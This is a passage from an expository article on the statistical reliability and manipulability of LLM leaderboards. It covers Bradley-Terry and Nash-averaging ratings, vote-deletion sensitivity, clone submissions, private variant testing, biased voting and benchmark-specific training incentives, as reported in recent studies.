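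When the results aren't additive, pooling makes some of Bradley-Terry's predictions wrong. More votes bring the payoff matrix closer to the truth, but they don't correct those predictions.

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that a measured average is far from its true value, to calculate how many votes make the whole table reliable. With 40 models, which form 780 pairs, an analyst needs about 2,100 votes per pair, or 1.6 million in all, to be 95% confident that every measured win rate is within five points of the truth. Reducing the margin to one point requires about 40 million votes in all.

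The bound is cautious, but small samples really do support very little. The same paper applied it to three versions of AlphaGo with 63, 65 and 133 games per pair. One version won both its match-ups and was the equilibrium of the measured table. The data guaranteed, with a confidence of only 78%, that no reply could gain more than 0.30 against it, which on the win-rate scale allows an opponent that wins 80% of games. (The tighter bound for antisymmetric tables halves that gain.)

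In the experiments in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019), the error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it took about four times as many. In a game with exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, the method found it at every sample size, but with little data it also accepted false ones. Publishing all the equilibria that the data allow would be more honest than publishing one, though a reader might then see several different leaders.

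### What smoothing can repair

One remedy is the penalty that Ma and colleagues add to the game, commonly based on the sum of the squared shares. They prove that the equilibrium moves by at most the change in the payoffs divided by the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty gives a steadier equilibrium, but one further from the solution of the original game.

In the example of A, B and C, a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared shares gives these ratings:

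| | A wins 51% against C | A wins 49% | A wins 51%, C entered twice | A wins 51%, C entered three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, ordinary equilibrium | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| B, smoothed | −0.033 | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.016 |
| C, smoothed | −0.018 | −0.011 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

Smoothing reduces B's jump from 0.10 to less than 0.01. With smoothing, however, adding a second copy of C raises B's rating by more than the sampling error did, and adding a third puts B above C. Anyone who can enter models can deliberately change the ratings this way.

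Logit equilibria partly solve this problem. They are smooth at any temperature above zero, and Liu and colleagues' target distribution counts exact copies only once. But two entries of the same model collect different votes, so the method would treat them as two models under the narrow similarity setting Liu and colleagues used in their experiments.

Another option is a mixture that does well for every table consistent with the data. Khalaf and colleagues mention statistical uncertainty as one use of their robust lotteries, although they tested them on groups of users. Suppose the analyst allows every value in the 95% interval for A against C, about five points either way. The robust lottery is then 84% A and 16% B if A wins 51% of the votes, and 77% A and 23% B if A wins 49%. B's payoff against the lottery is −0.084 in the first case and −0.077 in the second, so the jump has nearly disappeared.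 But in the worst case, the lottery now loses about two points instead of breaking even.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding copies or weaker variants of a model doesn't change any other model's weight. The proof requires the added model to be no better than the original in every table under consideration. An analyst who knows that two entries are the same model can impose this condition. If the entries have separate votes and aren't identified as copies, the intervals will allow tables in which the copy is better.

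Their other statistical guarantee lets the share of each user group vary by an amount that depends on the number of votes, about 1.5% for four language groups and 100,000 votes. But it treats the win rates within each group as known, and most of the noise would be in those rates. In their tests on Arena data, full protection for every group did reduce the gap between win rates on fitting votes and on held-out votes, from about 6% to 2%.

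Collecting more votes on the pairs that affect the ratings avoids the trade-off, because it doesn't change the rating rule. Here, extra votes between A and C settle the equilibrium, while extra votes between B and C add nothing once A is known to beat both. But halving the gap between two models quadruples the votes needed to tell which is better. An algorithm that stops only when one model is clearly better, such as alpha-rank's ResponseGraphUCB, would never stop when comparing the leader with a copy of itself, because the two are exactly even.

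### Two votes out of tens of thousands

Ordinary leaderboards can be fragile too. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that deleting two votes (0.003% of an older Arena dataset) changed the top model.

There are too many possible sets of deletions to test them all, so Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They treat the fitted scores as a smooth function of the weight on each vote and approximate the effect of setting a weight to zero. Then they delete the votes that most favor the leader and refit the scores. A flip in the refitted order is conclusive, but the lack of one isn't, because the search may have missed a set that would flip it. For about 50,000 votes, the check takes under three minutes on a laptop.

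Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversed and added votes. The table gives the fewest changes they found that put a different player first, with changes limited to 5% of the data.

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Arena, language-model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 | None found |
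| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 46 | None found |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 24 | 15 | 77 |

The additions are the most surprising, because the researchers chose only which models met, and the model with the higher score always won. Adding nine such battles changed Arena's leader. An operator who chooses the pairings can therefore affect a close ranking without altering any results.

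Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts. A wide gap between the top scores would also make it more robust, since they found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores. Human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than language models' judgments.

These results are worst cases, since the overall ranking hardly moved when Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random. When they required the challenger's whole confidence interval to end up above the leader's, it took about 13 times as many vote changes on average, though several datasets still failed within the limit. The confidence intervals already show that the top places are uncertain, so the two-vote result is mainly a reason not to read the ranking without them.

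An equilibrium rating depends on fewer votes than Bradley-Terry does, but it is more sensitive to each of them. In the example of A, B and C with 400 votes per pair, reversing five votes between A and C makes B joint first in the equilibrium rating, whereas B needs 23 reversals to overtake A under Bradley-Terry. As long as A beats both B and C, votes between B and C change the Bradley-Terry scores but not the Nash average. If a leader wins its closest match by 53 votes to 47, reversing four votes puts the challenger ahead in that match, so Nash averages from a typical Arena table would probably fail the same test.

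### Copies that collect their own votes

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how many places someone could raise a model on a leaderboard by adding copies of a different model. The best model to copy is one that the favoured model beats by more than its rivals do. They used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and added up to ten copies, each with the same results as the original. Most models rose by one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th.

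Nash averaging would stop this version of the attack because it is clone-invariant and the copies are exact. Fleisig and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to wins by models that beat many others. That cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places.

On a live leaderboard, however, each copy would collect its own votes. Hays and colleagues show that submitting copies benefits a company even if every voter follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because each copy is another chance to score high by luck and the company can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. In simulations based on Arena's scores from 1 January 2026, some models gained seven places or more from a single extra copy. The gains were larger on boards with 30 or fewer votes per pair.

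Clone invariance doesn't prevent this, because the copies' measured results differ. Suppose a model truly wins 49% of its contests with the leader, and the leader beats everyone else comfortably. With 400 votes between the two, the model has about a 33% chance of coming out ahead. If the company enters five copies, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. At least one copy must then be in the support, which gives the company a share of first place under Nash averaging through luck alone, because a mixture without the copies would contain only the leader, and one of the copies beats it.

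Under *You-Rank-We-Rank*, the remedy proposed by Hays and colleagues, each company ranks its own models in advance. The leaderboard then gives each model the lowest score among its own and those of the models its company ranked above it. If a company lists two copies of a model and the lower-ranked copy scores higher by chance, the other copy's score caps it. An extra copy therefore brings almost no advantage, and the leaderboard's operator doesn't need to know which entries are copies.

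The rule works less well if a company ranks its own models in the wrong order. A weak model placed first would lower the scores of all the others, although one variant ignores the company's order when the votes clearly contradict it. The same correction could be applied to Nash averages, but the proofs cover only Bradley-Terry scores.

### Private testing

A company can also exploit chance variation in scores by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper, most of whose authors worked at or with the AI company Cohere, a few large companies were able to do this.

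The researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that keeps the higher score is exploiting that noise.

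The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

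A rough calculation supports the lower figure for the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good variants will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one also finds a better model, and that part of the gain is legitimate. On the October 2026 board, 11 points spans about ten places below the leader, though LMArena calls the effect minimal.

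The boost fades as new votes come in. LMArena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Hays and colleagues recommend leaving the private votes out of the public ranking altogether, which removes the advantage at once.

Methods based on clone invariance cannot help here, because only one variant appears in the published table. That variant's lucky votes enter the payoff matrix just as they would enter a Bradley-Terry fit. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that the top score on any noisy leaderboard tends to be too high, even without private testing. Halving that excess takes about four times as many tasks.

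Uneven sampling was the other main complaint. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. It also found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly become very rare in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that it would mark retired models clearly.

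The two sides also quoted different shares for open models, 8.8% and 40.9%, mostly because they counted different things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and models with only public weights at another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's 40.9%.

In a payoff matrix of win rates, pairs of models that met more often don't get more influence, as they do in an unweighted Bradley-Terry fit. Arena's reweighting has addressed the same problem since 2025. But rarely shown models still have noisier results, and that noise can help them in an equilibrium, since a model with few votes is more likely to beat the leader by luck.

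### Biased votes and chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues also tested dishonest voting. A voter promoting model A votes for it whenever it appears, and otherwise votes for the weaker of the two models. With up to 10,000 added votes, this rule raised models by as many as 15 places. A slower method, which recalculated the scores before each vote, raised them by up to 20. Gains of two or three places often required fewer than 2,000 added votes.

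This works only if voters can recognise the models. For models with public weights, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the answer, and identified the right model more than 80% of the time. For models available only through a company's interface, they compared the wording with a fresh answer and were right 40% to 50% of the time.

Under Nash averaging, the attacker would need fewer votes but would have to cast them in particular matches. A model that trails the leader by 196 votes to 204 needs only nine more votes to overtake it. If a site with 300 models paired them evenly, only one battle in 44,850 would be between those two, and most other votes would be wasted. In practice, Arena shows strong models more often, so the attacker would have a much shorter wait. Clone invariance would not prevent the attack, because a false vote changes a model's results instead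 of duplicating them.

An attacker can also manipulate the rankings by choosing the prompts, even while voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues added battles in whichever language suited a model best. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and some models changed rank after only 500 added battles. Choosing prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics worked almost as well and would be harder to detect. Combining chosen prompts with copied models raised one model by 45 places.

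Ordinary Nash averaging would not stop this manipulation, because the prompts change the win rates before anyone solves the game. Adding a prompt player would cancel the effect of exact repeats, including the repeated battles in this experiment. But a real attacker would write new Hungarian prompts, and the prompt player might give them a large weight if they separated the leading models.

In these attacks, ten thousand votes were about a tenth of the data, and Fleisig and colleagues found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text board has more than five million votes, so the largest gains there would take hundreds of thousands of votes. Its smaller boards, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try the attacks on the live site.

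As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of Nash averaging, alpha-rank or deviation ratings under deleted votes, planted votes or private testing. In the closest experiments, Liu and colleagues copied prompts, and Khalaf and colleagues changed the mix of users. A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run, since studies of vote deletion use public Arena data.

### Training for the test

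A developer can also improve a model specifically for the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and no human voters, so the result doesn't measure the gain on the live site. Any gain there would be a real improvement in the model's results, so any rating based on those results would reward it.

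In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study the incentives that benchmarks create for developers. In their model, rewards depend only on rank, and each developer has a system of fixed underlying quality but can spend resources on benchmark-specific training to raise its score. They prove that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of such training.

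Suppose, for example, that two models have qualities of 5 and 4, each extra point of score costs 1, and first place is worth 3. If neither developer is spending anything, the weaker model's developer can take first place by spending slightly more than 1. The stronger model's developer can secure first place by spending slightly more than 2, because its rival would never spend more than 3. But then the rival does best to spend nothing, the stronger model's developer has no reason to keep spending, and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed spending levels is stable, just as no pair of fixed moves is stable in rock-paper-scissors. Developers might randomise, as players of that game do, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

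Chen and colleagues then study *tune-before-test*, in which the operator trains every model on the same benchmark data before scoring it. Because training has diminishing returns, a developer then needs much more of it to overtake a better model. If each extra point costs 10 instead of 1 in the example, the weaker developer would have to spend more than 10 to win 3, so it has no reason to try. Under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which no developer does extra training and the ranking follows underlying quality. In a test on one benchmark, after 3,000 training steps by the operator, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking.

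This addresses a problem that clone invariance doesn't, but it assumes that one number captures a model's quality on the benchmark. It also requires permission to train every model, which companies with closed models may refuse. Open-ended chat has no obvious equivalent of the training set.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats this behaviour as manipulation of an election in which the datasets are the voters. It assumes that targeting a dataset takes the same effort however far the model rises in that dataset's ranking, so a developer who targets one should aim for first place on it.

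Equilibrium weights could make it easier for a developer to choose which task to target. On AgentBench, web shopping had 86.5% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in an equal average. A model outside the support that gained ten points in web shopping would gain 8.65 points in its rating instead of 1.25. Once the model caught up with the leaders, the weights would shift and the developer would need a new target.

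Liu and colleagues' simulation suggests that such shifts encourage broader skills. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites related work by Donahue and Raghavan, in which ranking by plain win rate can make developers' models more alike, while some weighted win rates encourage specialisation. Chen and colleagues' model doesn't include weights that change with the entries, so it doesn't show whether such weights would calm or prolong the chase between developers.
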